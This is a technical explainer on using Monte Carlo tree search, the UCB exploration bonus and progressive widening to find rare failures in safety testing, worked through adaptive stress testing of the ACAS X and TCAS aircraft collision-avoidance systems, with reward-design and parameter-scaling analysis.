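# Searching for rare failures with tree search: how the UCB exploration bonus and progressive widening behave in safety testing

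## What are UCB, tree search and a rare failure?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is an algorithm for planning a sequence of choices. It runs many simulations, stores their results in a tree of possible sequences, and uses them to choose which sequence to simulate next. MCTS became known through programs that play Go, and safety engineers now use it to look for ways an automated system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft's collision warning, can fail. In a simulator, the algorithm chooses the gusts of wind, sensor errors or other drivers' manoeuvres, and searches for a combination that ends in an accident.

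Two parts of the algorithm determine which options it simulates. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bonus raises the priority of options that have been tried only a few times. Progressive widening limits how quickly new options enter the tree. Both come from work on games and gambling problems, where almost every trial yields some useful information, but most trials yield very little when failures are rare.

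### The cost of waiting for a failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for failures of ACAS X, a system that monitors the traffic around an airliner and tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The simulator puts two aircraft on courses that bring them near each other and moves them forward one second at a time, for at most 50 steps. Until the system issues an alert, the pilots follow random commands for speed changes, climb rates and turns, drawn from a statistical model of US airspace radar records. After a first alert, the pilot carries on for five seconds and then follows the vertical instruction. The random commands are the disturbances, meaning the inputs from the environment that a tester can set. The failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally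 and 100 feet vertically.

Near mid-air collisions are rare when aircraft use ACAS X. Lee and colleagues cite an evaluation of almost six million simulated encounters in which the probability of such a collision was 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 5,700.

Suppose a tester runs the simulator repeatedly with random pilots. If each run fails independently with probability p, the average wait for a failure is 1/p runs, which here is 5,700. (Call the average wait W. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − p the tester is back at the start, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.) The wait varies a lot. After 1/p runs there is still a 37% chance of having seen no failure, and a tester needs about 3/p runs, or 17,000, to be 95% sure of seeing one.

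A fast simulator can manage 17,000 runs. But the number of runs needed grows in proportion as the system gets safer, so finding a failure with a probability of one in a billion takes a billion runs on average. Testing one particular starting position can also take more runs, because the figure of one in 5,700 is an average over many positions, some far safer than others. Lee and colleagues fixed the starting position of each encounter and compared tree search with random simulation at equal computing time. Over 100 encounters, random simulation found no near mid-air collisions at any of the time budgets they tried. In a separate experiment with 2,000 runs per encounter, tree search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters.

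Testing every possibility isn't feasible either. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) identifies the size of the search space as a second difficulty, alongside rarity. Even if a pilot could choose from only ten commands each second, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible sequences over 50 seconds.

### Any failure, the most likely failure, or the probability of failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three different tasks that testers might want a search to do. Below, x is a whole sequence of disturbances and p(x) is its probability under the disturbance model.

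- **Falsification** asks for any x that makes the system violate its safety requirement.
- **Most-likely-failure analysis** asks for the x with the highest p(x) among all those that end in a violation.
- **Failure probability estimation** asks how often a violation occurs when x is drawn at random from the model.

The tasks require different answers. Falsification needs only one sequence of events that ends in failure, however absurd. Such a sequence can be worthless. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid that crash. Their method, adaptive stress testing, therefore looks for the most likely failure. Estimating the probability of failure requires many failures, or at least a correct weighting of the few that are found. With plain random runs, the estimate is the share of runs that failed. Its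 typical relative error after n runs is about 1/√(np), where p is the probability of failure. At p = 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, an error of 10% requires more than half a million runs. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) call direct sampling inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures.

Tree search serves the first two tasks. It steers simulations towards failures, so the share of its runs that fail doesn't directly measure how often the system would fail in use. The Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of the field, recommends estimating that rate with importance sampling, which also steers towards failures but corrects for the steering afterwards.

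### Bandit problems and regret

Steering raises a dilemma that statisticians have studied since the 1930s. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide whether to put the next coin into the machine that has paid best so far or into one that has hardly been tried. This is called the multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine, and its options are called "arms". According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, the original motivation was medical, with a doctor choosing one of several treatments for the next patient with a disease.

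The standard version has K arms. Each arm i pays a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean μᵢ. Let μ⋆ be the mean of the best arm. There are two ways to score a strategy.

Cumulative regret is the total reward lost over all n trials compared with playing the best arm every time. It equals the sum, over the arms, of the gap μ⋆ − μᵢ times the number of trials that arm i received. Simple regret is the gap between μ⋆ and the mean of the arm that the strategy recommends after the last trial, so rewards lost during the trials don't count. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two examples. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every wrong choice harms a patient, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics firm that compares several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it will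 sell, so simple regret is the relevant measure.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be on some arrangement of the arms. Low cumulative regret requires giving inferior arms very few trials, so if the best arm does badly at first, the strategy will sometimes not try it enough to correct the error. In the long run, spreading trials evenly gives a better final recommendation. But Bubeck and colleagues also showed that strategies built for low cumulative regret can give a better one when the number of trials is small or moderate.

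### The UCB1 rule

The best-known strategy for low cumulative regret is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced and analysed. The player tries every arm once. From then on, each trial goes to the arm with the highest value of

mean reward of arm i + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of trials so far and nᵢ the number that went to arm i. The square root is the UCB bonus. It shrinks as an arm collects trials and grows, very slowly, while the others do.

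The bonus is the width of a confidence interval. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that the average of s independent rewards between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by a or more. The bound is e^(−2sa²), and setting a = √(2 ln n / s) makes it n⁻⁴, which is one in a hundred million for n = 100. An arm's true mean is therefore almost certainly no higher than its average reward plus the bonus, and UCB1 plays the arm for which this optimistic estimate is highest. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The player earns a good reward if the optimism is justified, and otherwise the extra trial lowers the estimate.

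Take three arms after 100 trials:

| Arm | Trials | Mean reward | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| B | 30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| C | 10 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

UCB1 plays C, the arm with the worst record, because after ten trials its true mean could still be much higher. If C keeps returning 0.20, UCB1 plays it seven times in a row. By then C's sum has dropped to 0.94, below B's 0.96, so UCB1 plays B next.

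Auer and colleagues proved that an arm whose mean lies Δ below the best receives, on average, at most about 8 ln n / Δ² of n trials. If the means in the table were the true ones, C would get no more than about 820 of the first 10,000 trials. Total regret therefore grows only logarithmically with n, and Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no strategy can achieve slower growth on every problem. The exact size of the bonus matters less than its form. In their experiments, Auer and colleagues replaced it with a version that accounts for each arm's observed variance. This version did substantially better in almost every case, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

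### From one choice to a tree of choices

A bandit problem repeats a single decision, whereas a game of Go or an aircraft encounter involves a long chain of decisions, and the value of an early one depends on what follows. Coulom's 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* described a way to handle such chains in the Go program Crazy Stone. The methods that worked for chess had worked poorly for Go, largely because nobody could write a reliable formula for how good a position is. Crazy Stone evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end and combining the scores, and it kept a tree in memory so that later games concentrated on the better moves. The program won a computer-Go tournament on the small 9 × 9 board, though Coulom attributed much of that to luck over six rounds.

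Each pass of MCTS has four steps, which the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes under slightly different names. In the aircraft problem, the root of the tree is the starting position and each branch is one second of pilot commands. A pass through this tree goes as follows.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm follows branches already in the tree and picks one at each node according to the stored results. Say it goes three seconds deep.
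2. **Expansion.** It then adds a new node for a situation that the tree does not yet contain.
3. **Rollout.** From there the simulation continues with random pilot commands until the aircraft collide or the 50 steps are over.
4. **Backup.** The result of the run updates the record of every branch on the path back to the root.

Suppose a run without a failure is scored as minus its miss distance, the closest the two aircraft came to each other, and this run's miss distance was 900 feet. A branch near the root that averaged −1,400 over nine earlier runs now averages −1,350 over ten, which makes it slightly more attractive in the next selection step.

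Coulom's program selected moves with a formula tuned for Go. In the same year Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed to treat every node of the tree as a bandit problem of its own, with the branches as arms, and to apply UCB1 there. They called the result UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". At each node it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln N / N(a))

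where Q(a) is the average result of the runs that took action a at this node, N(a) is their number, and N is the number of visits to the node. With c = √2 this is UCB1. The exploration constant c is there because results in a tree need not lie between 0 and 1, and because the rewards below a node drift: as the search finds better continuations further down, an action's average changes even though the action has not. Hoeffding's inequality in its basic form does not cover that, and Kocsis and Szepesvári had to show that a suitably enlarged bonus still works. They also tested UCT on artificial game trees with B moves per turn and D turns. The number of runs it needed to settle on the right first move grew roughly as B^(D/2), the square root of the number of possible games. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, which sampled moves uniformly, levelled off at a substantial error rate.

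All this assumes that a node has few enough actions for the search to try each one several times. If the set of actions is huge or continuous, such as all possible pilot commands, the search would try a new action on every visit and never return to an old one. Progressive widening prevents this by capping the number of actions at a node and raising the cap slowly as the number of visits grows.

### How a test differs from a game

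A Go program has to choose a move that holds up against whatever the opponent does next, and a high average over many continuations is reasonable evidence that it will. But a tester controls every disturbance and needs only one sequence that ends in failure. A branch with 999 harmless continuations and one that ends in failure has a poor average, even though it contains what the tester is looking for. The failure sequence may also turn up in the random part of a run, which the tree never stores. Lee and colleagues expected this to happen usually, so they had their program separately record the best complete run so far.

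A wasted trial in testing also hurts no one. It only uses computing time, and the amount is the same whether or not the run was promising. In the classical bandit problem, a gambler loses a coin on a wasted trial and a doctor may lose a patient. Game search is like testing in that a wasted trial does no harm. Coulom remarked in 2006 that searching bad moves is harmless as long as the program finally selects a good one, and Bubeck and colleagues began their work on simple regret from the same observation about Go. Tree search nevertheless adopted UCB1, whose formula is designed to keep cumulative regret low. Coulom did see a reason to favour good moves inside the tree, because they should count for more in the average that the node passes upwards. That argument is much weaker if the tester wants something other than the average.

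Safety testing differs most sharply from Go in its rewards. Every random game of Go ends with a score, and the scores vary. If a test run is given a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and only one run in 5,700 fails, nearly every branch has an average of exactly 0 for a long time. The branches then differ only in their exploration bonus, which is always largest for the branch with the fewest trials, so the search spreads its runs evenly and does little better than random simulation. Testers therefore add a graded signal such as the miss distance, which according to Lee and colleagues can speed up the search greatly. How much it helps depends on whether near misses and failures begin in similar ways. In some of the collisions that Lee and colleagues found, two aircraft flew level at different altitudes until one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just as they were about to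 pass. The flight was ordinary until that manoeuvre, and a random continuation from just before it would nearly always have left the aircraft well apart.

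## How is a search for failures turned into a tree search problem?

A tree search needs a player, a set of moves and a score. In adaptive stress testing (AST), the player is the environment and its moves are disturbances. It chooses one at every time step, and the system under test reacts as it would in service. The score depends on whether the run ends in a failure and on how likely its disturbances were. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to test a prototype of ACAS X. The full account, a 2020 journal article by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, adds a version that compares two systems.

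### The objective

Let sₜ be the state of the simulator at step t and xₜ the disturbance at that step. Lee and colleagues assume that the disturbance model gives each xₜ a likelihood p(xₜ | sₜ) that depends only on the current state, so the likelihood of a whole sequence is a product. AST looks for the sequence that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), on condition that the final state s_T is a failure.

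*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two reasons for wanting this sequence. It shows engineers a way in which the system fails, and its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure. But the bound applies to each failure separately, and a million sequences, each slightly less likely, can together make up almost all of the risk.

The objective takes the starting state s₀ as given and doesn't count the likelihood of getting into it. The most likely failure from s₀ can therefore be irrelevant if s₀ never occurs. In one near-collision in the ACAS X tests, the aircraft started out heading away from each other while turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether real aircraft would ever reach that position.

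Continuous disturbances create a second difficulty. The probability that a pilot picks any exact climb rate is zero, so the ACAS X tests use probability densities, whose values depend on the unit of measurement. The choice of unit affects how failures compare because the simulation stops as soon as a failure occurs, so runs differ in length. A failure at 36 seconds has twelve fewer factors in its product than one at 48 seconds. If the climb rate is random in all twelve extra seconds, changing its unit from feet per minute to feet per second multiplies each of those densities by 60, and the later failure's density grows by a factor of 60¹², or about 2 × 10²¹, relative to the earlier one's. With continuous disturbances, "most likely" therefore has a clear meaning only among failures with the same number of random draws. Lee and colleagues describe the density of a path as an unnormalised measure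 of how likely it is.

### The reward

Tree search maximises a sum of rewards, so it can't work directly with a condition such as "the final state is a failure". Lee and colleagues therefore turn the objective into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice, in which a player in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Their reward has three parts.

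| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a constant of zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| Any earlier step | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) |

The logarithm is there because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying likelihoods. Over a whole run the rewards add up to the return

G = L + R_E after a failure, or G = L − d otherwise,

where L is the sum of the log-likelihoods of the steps. All failures earn the same R_E, however severe they are. Once the search has found one, it can only improve its score by finding a likelier one.

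Lee and colleagues state that maximising this return also maximises the original objective. Among failures this is clearly true, since R_E is the same for all of them and the one with the highest L wins. The doubtful case is a harmless run that is so much more likely than any failure that it wins despite the penalty. To rule that out, every harmless run must satisfy

R_E + d > L(harmless run) − L(most likely failure).

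The left side is the gap between the failure bonus and the miss penalty. If the gap always exceeds the whole range of log-likelihoods that runs can have, every failure outranks every harmless run. Lee and colleagues say the gap must be "sufficiently large" but don't give a size. The gap needed grows as the failure gets rarer, and nobody knows the failure's likelihood before the search.

The example below uses four invented runs of one encounter, with R_E = 0. The last two columns differ only in the unit of the miss distance.

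| Run | L | Closest distance | Return with d in feet | Return with d in kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | −40 | – | −40 | −40 |
| Failure B | −55 | – | −55 | −55 |
| Harmless run C | −10 | 300 feet | −310 | −10.09 |
| Harmless run D | −12 | 900 feet | −912 | −12.27 |

With feet, the search returns failure A, which is the right answer. With kilometres, it returns harmless run C and ranks both failures last.

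The published derivation hides this problem. Its last line replaces the sum of log-likelihoods by the product of the likelihoods and leaves R_E and −d as they were, and the article justifies the step by "the convexity of the logarithm function". The logarithm is concave, and neither property would permit the step. Taking the exponential of a sum turns all of it into a product, including the terms at the end, so the reward in fact ranks runs by

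likelihood × e^(R_E) after a failure, and likelihood × e^(−d) otherwise.

A miss of 300 feet divides the likelihood of a harmless run by e³⁰⁰, and differences in likelihood are unlikely to make up for that. The same miss expressed as 0.09 kilometres divides it by only 1.1. The formula as printed makes the reward look much less sensitive to scale than it is. It would rank failure A above run C even in kilometres, because a product of probabilities lies between 0 and 1 and a small penalty is enough to outweigh it.

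The error probably did no damage in the ACAS X tests. *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists no value for R_E, but *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives 0 as the usual choice, so the miss distance is the whole gap. Aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision stay at least 100 feet apart, which makes the gap at least 100. The failures for which Lee and colleagues report densities have log-likelihoods between about −43 and −8, so a harmless run would need a log-likelihood above 57 to beat even the least likely of them. That is possible, because densities can exceed 1, but none of the reported paths comes near it.

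Other applications may not have a convenient unit. Koren and colleagues write the reward with a separate large penalty for any run that ends without a failure, and make the distance term optional. In their example of a pole balanced on a moving cart, the penalty is 10,000 and the weight on the normalised distance is 1,000. They describe the ACAS X tests as a case with an infinite penalty and no distance term, which doesn't match the journal article's use of miss distance. An infinite penalty would meet the condition above, but it would be useless in a tree search that averages returns, because one run without a failure would give a branch an average of minus infinity. Very large finite penalties also change the scale of the returns, and so the weight of the exploration bonus. The program can protect its final answer from these problems by storing the most likely failing run separately, whatever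 its return.

### Random seeds as moves

Tree search repeatedly returns to earlier situations to try different continuations. Lee and colleagues needed a workaround to do this with ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied as a compiled program. The program can be started and moved forward one step at a time, but users cannot read, save or restore its internal record of what has happened so far.

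The solution relies on the fact that a computer's random number generator always produces the same numbers from the same starting number, called the seed. Lee and colleagues let the search choose a seed for each second of the encounter. The simulator uses the seed to draw the pilots' commands from the airspace model, then advances one second. It returns the likelihood of those commands, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. A node in the tree is the list of seeds that leads to it. To return to a node, the program resets the simulator and replays the list, which restores every hidden variable to its earlier value. Lee and colleagues call the algorithm MCTS-SA, for "Monte Carlo tree search for seed-action simulators".

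Replaying adds little computation, because every run starts from the beginning of the encounter anyway. A search with 2,000 runs of at most 50 steps each calls the simulator's step function at most 100,000 times. Engineers can also apply the method to large simulators made of many separate modules, because they only need to control the seed and don't have to save each module's state.

The program picks new seeds uniformly at random, and each seed yields a disturbance drawn from the disturbance model. The search therefore tries ordinary pilot behaviour often and extreme behaviour rarely, even before the reward for likelihood has any influence. This keeps the search close to realistic flights, but finding a failure that requires several extreme commands in a row takes several unlikely draws.

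The search also can't adjust a disturbance. Seed 4,712 may produce a gentle descent and seed 4,713 a steep left turn. If a descent almost causes a collision, the search can't use a nearby seed to try a slightly steeper one. It can only keep that descent or draw another disturbance at random. *AdaStress*, a software package by Rory Lipkis and Adrian Agogino that implements AST, supports both this black-box setup and a "gray-box" one, in which the search works with the random variables directly. This makes adjustment possible, but the simulator has to expose those variables.

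### One run of MCTS-SA

Each run of the algorithm goes through the same steps.

1. The program resets the simulator and starts at the root with an empty list of seeds.
2. At each node it adds one to the visit count N and compares the number of seeds already tried there with k·N^α, the cap set by progressive widening. If the number is below the cap, it draws a new seed. An untried seed has an infinite exploration bonus, so the program uses it at once.
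3. If the node is at its cap, the program picks one of the existing seeds by the UCT rule, using each seed's average return so far.
4. The simulator advances one second with the chosen seed, and the program extends the list and repeats from step 2 until it reaches a list that isn't in the tree.
5. It adds that list as a new node and completes the run as a rollout, drawing a random seed for every remaining second.
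6. It updates the averages along the path. The average for a seed includes only the rewards from that second onwards.
7. If the return of the whole run is the highest so far, the program stores its full list of seeds.

Suppose a run passes through three seeds in the tree, with log-likelihoods of −0.9, −1.1 and −0.4. The rollout adds −26, and the aircraft miss each other by 640 feet. The return is −668.4, which enters the first seed's average. The second seed receives −667.5 and the third −666.4. The miss distance accounts for 640 of the 668 points, so before the first failure, the search mostly favors runs that bring the aircraft closer together, and likelihood only decides between runs with similar miss distances.

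MCTS-SA ends by returning a complete run, which it may have simulated only once, whereas a Go program returns a move, usually the one with the best record at the root. Anyone can reproduce a recorded collision exactly by replaying at most 50 seeds.

The result is the best run among those the program tried, and different random draws could produce a more likely failure. Koren and colleagues warn that AST can settle on a local optimum, meaning a failure that is best only among similar ones, and that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

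### Failures of ACAS X with two and three aircraft

Lee and colleagues used an exploration constant of c = 100, with k = 0.5 and α = 0.85 for progressive widening, in every test for which they list settings. They give no reason for these values, and a constant of 100 may or may not suit miss distances in the hundreds or thousands of feet.

Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions for the two-aircraft test from the airspace model, and 2,000 runs per encounter led to collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. For the three-aircraft test, they placed the aircraft on a circle, all heading for the centre, so that without intervention their paths would cross after about 40 seconds. 1,000 runs per encounter were enough to find a near-collision in 25 of 100 encounters. The higher figure doesn't show how much harder a third aircraft makes the task, because the starting positions in the three-aircraft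 test were designed to be far more dangerous.

Several of the two-aircraft collisions depended on timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilot needed another three seconds to react. The near-collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter, on a path with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. In other cases a pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it, though ACAS X resolved most such encounters. Another collision combined a turn at about one and a half times the standard rate with a fast descent by the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues found that most of the collisions had several causes.

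They judged these scenarios to be very rare in practice, and some to be even rarer than the model suggests. Real aircraft receive a traffic alert, a warning about nearby aircraft that comes well before the first instruction to climb or descend, and pilots who have had one are less likely to dive suddenly towards another aircraft. The simulator leaves out this effect. The "most likely failure" is the most likely one under the model, which here overstated the likelihood of sudden dives.

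The three-aircraft test exposed a weakness in the system's logic. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs by sending messages that settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In some of the collisions, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, and ACAS X told all of them to hold the same climb rate. They closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The example in the article has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, far higher than in the two-aircraft cases. The developers already knew of this design flaw and were working on it, but the search found it without any information about the system's internals.

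### The comparison with random simulation

Given more computing time, tree search found collisions in more encounters, while random simulation still found none. Lee and colleagues compared the two by computing time on the same laptop rather than by number of runs. This is fair to random simulation because tree search spends some of its time on bookkeeping.

It is still surprising that random simulation found no collisions. At the rate of one in 5,700 from the large evaluation of ACAS X, 2,000 random runs from each of 100 starting positions would produce about 35. The time limits may have allowed far fewer runs, and the evaluation used a later version of ACAS X than this test. Another possible reason is that a few dangerous starting positions account for most of that rate, and a sample of 100 can easily miss them. In that case, most of the 18 collisions from the two-aircraft test are very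 unlikely sequences from fairly ordinary starting positions, and they contribute little to the overall rate. Tree search would then be finding failures that random simulation almost never reaches, rather than finding the usual ones faster.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the tree, the UCB bonus or progressive widening is necessary, because tree search uses the miss distance in every run and random simulation never does. A much simpler program could also use the miss distance, by keeping the closest encounter so far and changing a few seconds of it.

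### Failures that another system would avoid

Before ACAS X, the international standard was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). On three large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS. A system that is safer on average can still fail in situations that the old one handled well, and a regulator would want to know about them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed a search for these situations in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

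The search runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the system under test and one with the baseline, and gives both the same seeds. MCTS-SA treats the pair as a single simulator, so the algorithm stays the same and only the reward differs.

| Outcome | System under test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | +R_E | −R_E |
| No failure | −d₁ | +d₂ |

The log-likelihoods of both simulations are added at each step. The highest scores should go to likely encounters in which the first system fails and the second keeps the aircraft well apart.

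This reward needs a larger failure bonus than the original. Suppose that in one run the system under test fails and the baseline keeps the aircraft 300 feet apart. Leaving out the log-likelihoods, the score is R_E + 300. In a second run neither system fails, and the aircraft miss each other by 800 feet with the system under test and 2,000 feet with the baseline. The score is −800 + 2,000 = 1,200. The first run scores higher only if R_E is greater than 900. With R_E = 0, the usual value in ordinary AST, the search could find a run in which only the system under test fails and rank it below one in which neither system fails.

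Two simulations with the same seed draw the same disturbances as long as the collision avoidance systems behave alike. Once one system issues an instruction that the other doesn't, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different pilot commands. Some of the difference in outcome may then come from the commands rather than from the systems themselves. Replaying the failing run's exact commands with the other system, wherever its instructions leave the pilots free to choose, would help separate the two causes.

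Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 runs each. Each encounter took three hours on one processor, so the full search took about 8,100 processor hours. They kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each search. They added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerated hard against an instruction, because the ACAS X team already knew about collisions of that kind and wanted to see others. Then they swapped the roles of the two systems and repeated the test.

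| System under test | Baseline | Runs kept | Runs with a failure | Starting positions with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

The failures of ACAS X point to a drawback of alerting later than TCAS. Later alerts spare pilots many unnecessary alarms but leave less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one example, an aircraft flew straight and level while another turned towards it and climbed at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X couldn't resolve the conflict in time, whereas TCAS alerted both aircraft earlier and kept them apart. This path had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, the highest that Lee and colleagues report for any failure.

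TCAS also failed in other ways, as in one encounter where two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following the instructions brought them closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and the new manoeuvres led to a third crossing and a near-collision. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and kept to them. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because ACAS X has a better method of tracking altitude, since both systems estimate the other aircraft's climb rate from altitudes rounded to 25 feet.

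Lee and colleagues call it reassuring that the search found 39.3% more failing runs for TCAS than for ACAS X (39 against 28), in line with large random simulations. These counts are weak evidence that the systems differ, because several of the ten runs kept from one search can be variants of the same collision. Counting starting positions is better. If both systems were equally prone to such failures and the encounters were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. But both kinds of count measure how often this search succeeded within 3,000 runs, which depends on the reward and the settings as well as on the safety of the two systems.

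## How large should the exploration bonus be when failures are rare?

The exploration constant c has the same unit as the returns. If a tester multiplies both c and every return by ten, the search makes the same choices. If the tester multiplies only the returns, the bonus has a tenth of its former weight relative to them. The value c = 100 from the ACAS X tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the returns of competing seeds are.

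### Returns that mix feet and log-likelihoods

The UCB1 guarantee holds for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and some other limit b, *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments* (Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, 2007) gives the bonus as b√(2 ln n / nᵢ), so c = √2 · b. The paper notes that b is usually guessed in advance. Guessing too high makes UCB1 perform worse, because its actual regret grows with b².

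Lee and colleagues don't report the size of the bonus in their tests, but it can be calculated from their settings. After 2,000 runs, progressive widening allows 0.5 × 2,000^0.85 ≈ 320 seeds at the root, so each seed has had about six visits on average. The typical bonus is then 100 × √(ln 2,000 / 6.25) ≈ 110. The figure is almost the same for their searches with 1,000 and 3,000 runs.

The log-likelihoods of the ACAS X failures with published densities span only 35 points, about a third of a typical bonus. Miss distances can differ by hundreds or thousands of points if they are in feet, like the other distances in the article.

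Every seed gets a bonus, so the effect of its size depends on how many extra visits a seed with a higher average return collects before its bonus shrinks enough to cancel its lead. Suppose that after 2,000 runs there is one such seed, and the others have six visits each. The table shows how many visits that seed receives before the UCT rule scores it level with the others. The numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

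| c | Lead of 35 points | Lead of 100 points | Lead of 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all | all | all |
| 100 | 13 | 480 | all |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 7,000 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

"All" means the lead is larger than the entire bonus of the other seeds. The better seed then gets every further run except those that go to newly added seeds. With c = 100 and a lead of 300 feet, the other seeds would get no further runs until the root had more than 10²³ visits.

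With c = 100, miss distance therefore dominates before the first failure, and the search is nearly greedy. This is risky because an average over six runs is unreliable. If miss distances have a standard deviation of 1,000 feet, the average of six has a standard error of about 400 feet, so a lead of 300 feet can easily be luck. After the first failure, in parts of the tree where nearly every run fails, the returns differ only in likelihood, and the bonus is too large. Even a lead of 35 points only doubles a seed's visits, so the search for a more likely failure becomes little more than random sampling with the best run saved.

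Choosing c according to the theory doesn't solve the problem. If miss distances range over 5,000 feet, UCB1 requires a c of about 7,000. A seed that is 300 feet better would then get 6.5 visits instead of six, so the search would hardly differ from random simulation. The UCB1 guarantee becomes useful only when each seed has had far more than six visits. But Audibert and colleagues showed that setting the bonus below a certain limit is dangerous, because regret can then grow as a power of the number of trials instead of logarithmically.

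### Published values and what they were tested on

Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026), in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, used an exploration constant of c = 1.4, which was tiny compared with their returns. They applied MCTS-SA to ageing tests of computer chips, in which each move sets the voltage, current, temperature and duration of one step. A run succeeds, earning 20,000 points, if one kind of wear becomes measurable before either of two others destroys the chip. Random runs had an average return of about −13,000, and the search's best run reached 21,970. A seed with two of the root's 5,000 visits gets a bonus of about 3 points.

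By the end of the search, one of the 70 seeds at the root had received 97% of the visits. Elhagrasy and colleagues take this as a sign of convergence, but with such a small bonus the search would also have settled on a seed that was merely lucky early on. The success rate did rise, from 20% in the first 500 runs to 54% in the last 500. But the task was easier than finding rare failures, because even random runs succeeded 16% of the time.

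They also tried c = 2.0, and 34% of runs succeeded, compared with 36% to 39% in three searches with c = √2. They concluded that the constant matters little. But both values are tiny compared with returns in the thousands, so the comparison could hardly have shown an effect.

One search per setting is too few. In a simple test with two arms, Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, found that averages over 1,000 or fewer repetitions were unreliable, and used 50,000. The strategy does well in most repetitions, but in a few it neglects the best arm for a very long time, and these few strongly affect the average.

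The next table compares published exploration constants with the range of the returns. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) gives √2 as the typical value for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Source | c | Returns | c divided by their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues (UCB1); Pozanco and colleagues | 1.41 | 0 to 1 | 1.41 |
| Garivier and Cappé, for their tests of UCB | 0.71 | 0 to 1 | 0.71 |
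| Lee and colleagues | 100 | Log-likelihoods minus miss distance | 0.02, if distances range over 5,000 feet |
| Elhagrasy and colleagues | 1.4 and 2.0 | About −13,000 (random average) to 22,000 (best run) | 0.00004 and 0.00006 |

Normalising the returns makes such values comparable. Garivier and Cappé advise rescaling rewards to the interval from 0 to 1. A program can do this by subtracting the worst return seen so far and dividing by the difference between the best and the worst. The weight of the bonus then no longer depends on whether miss distance is measured in feet or kilometres. But a tester still has to choose c. If the original returns ranged over 5,000 feet, c = √2 after rescaling is equivalent to the row for 7,000 in the first table, where the search is nearly random.

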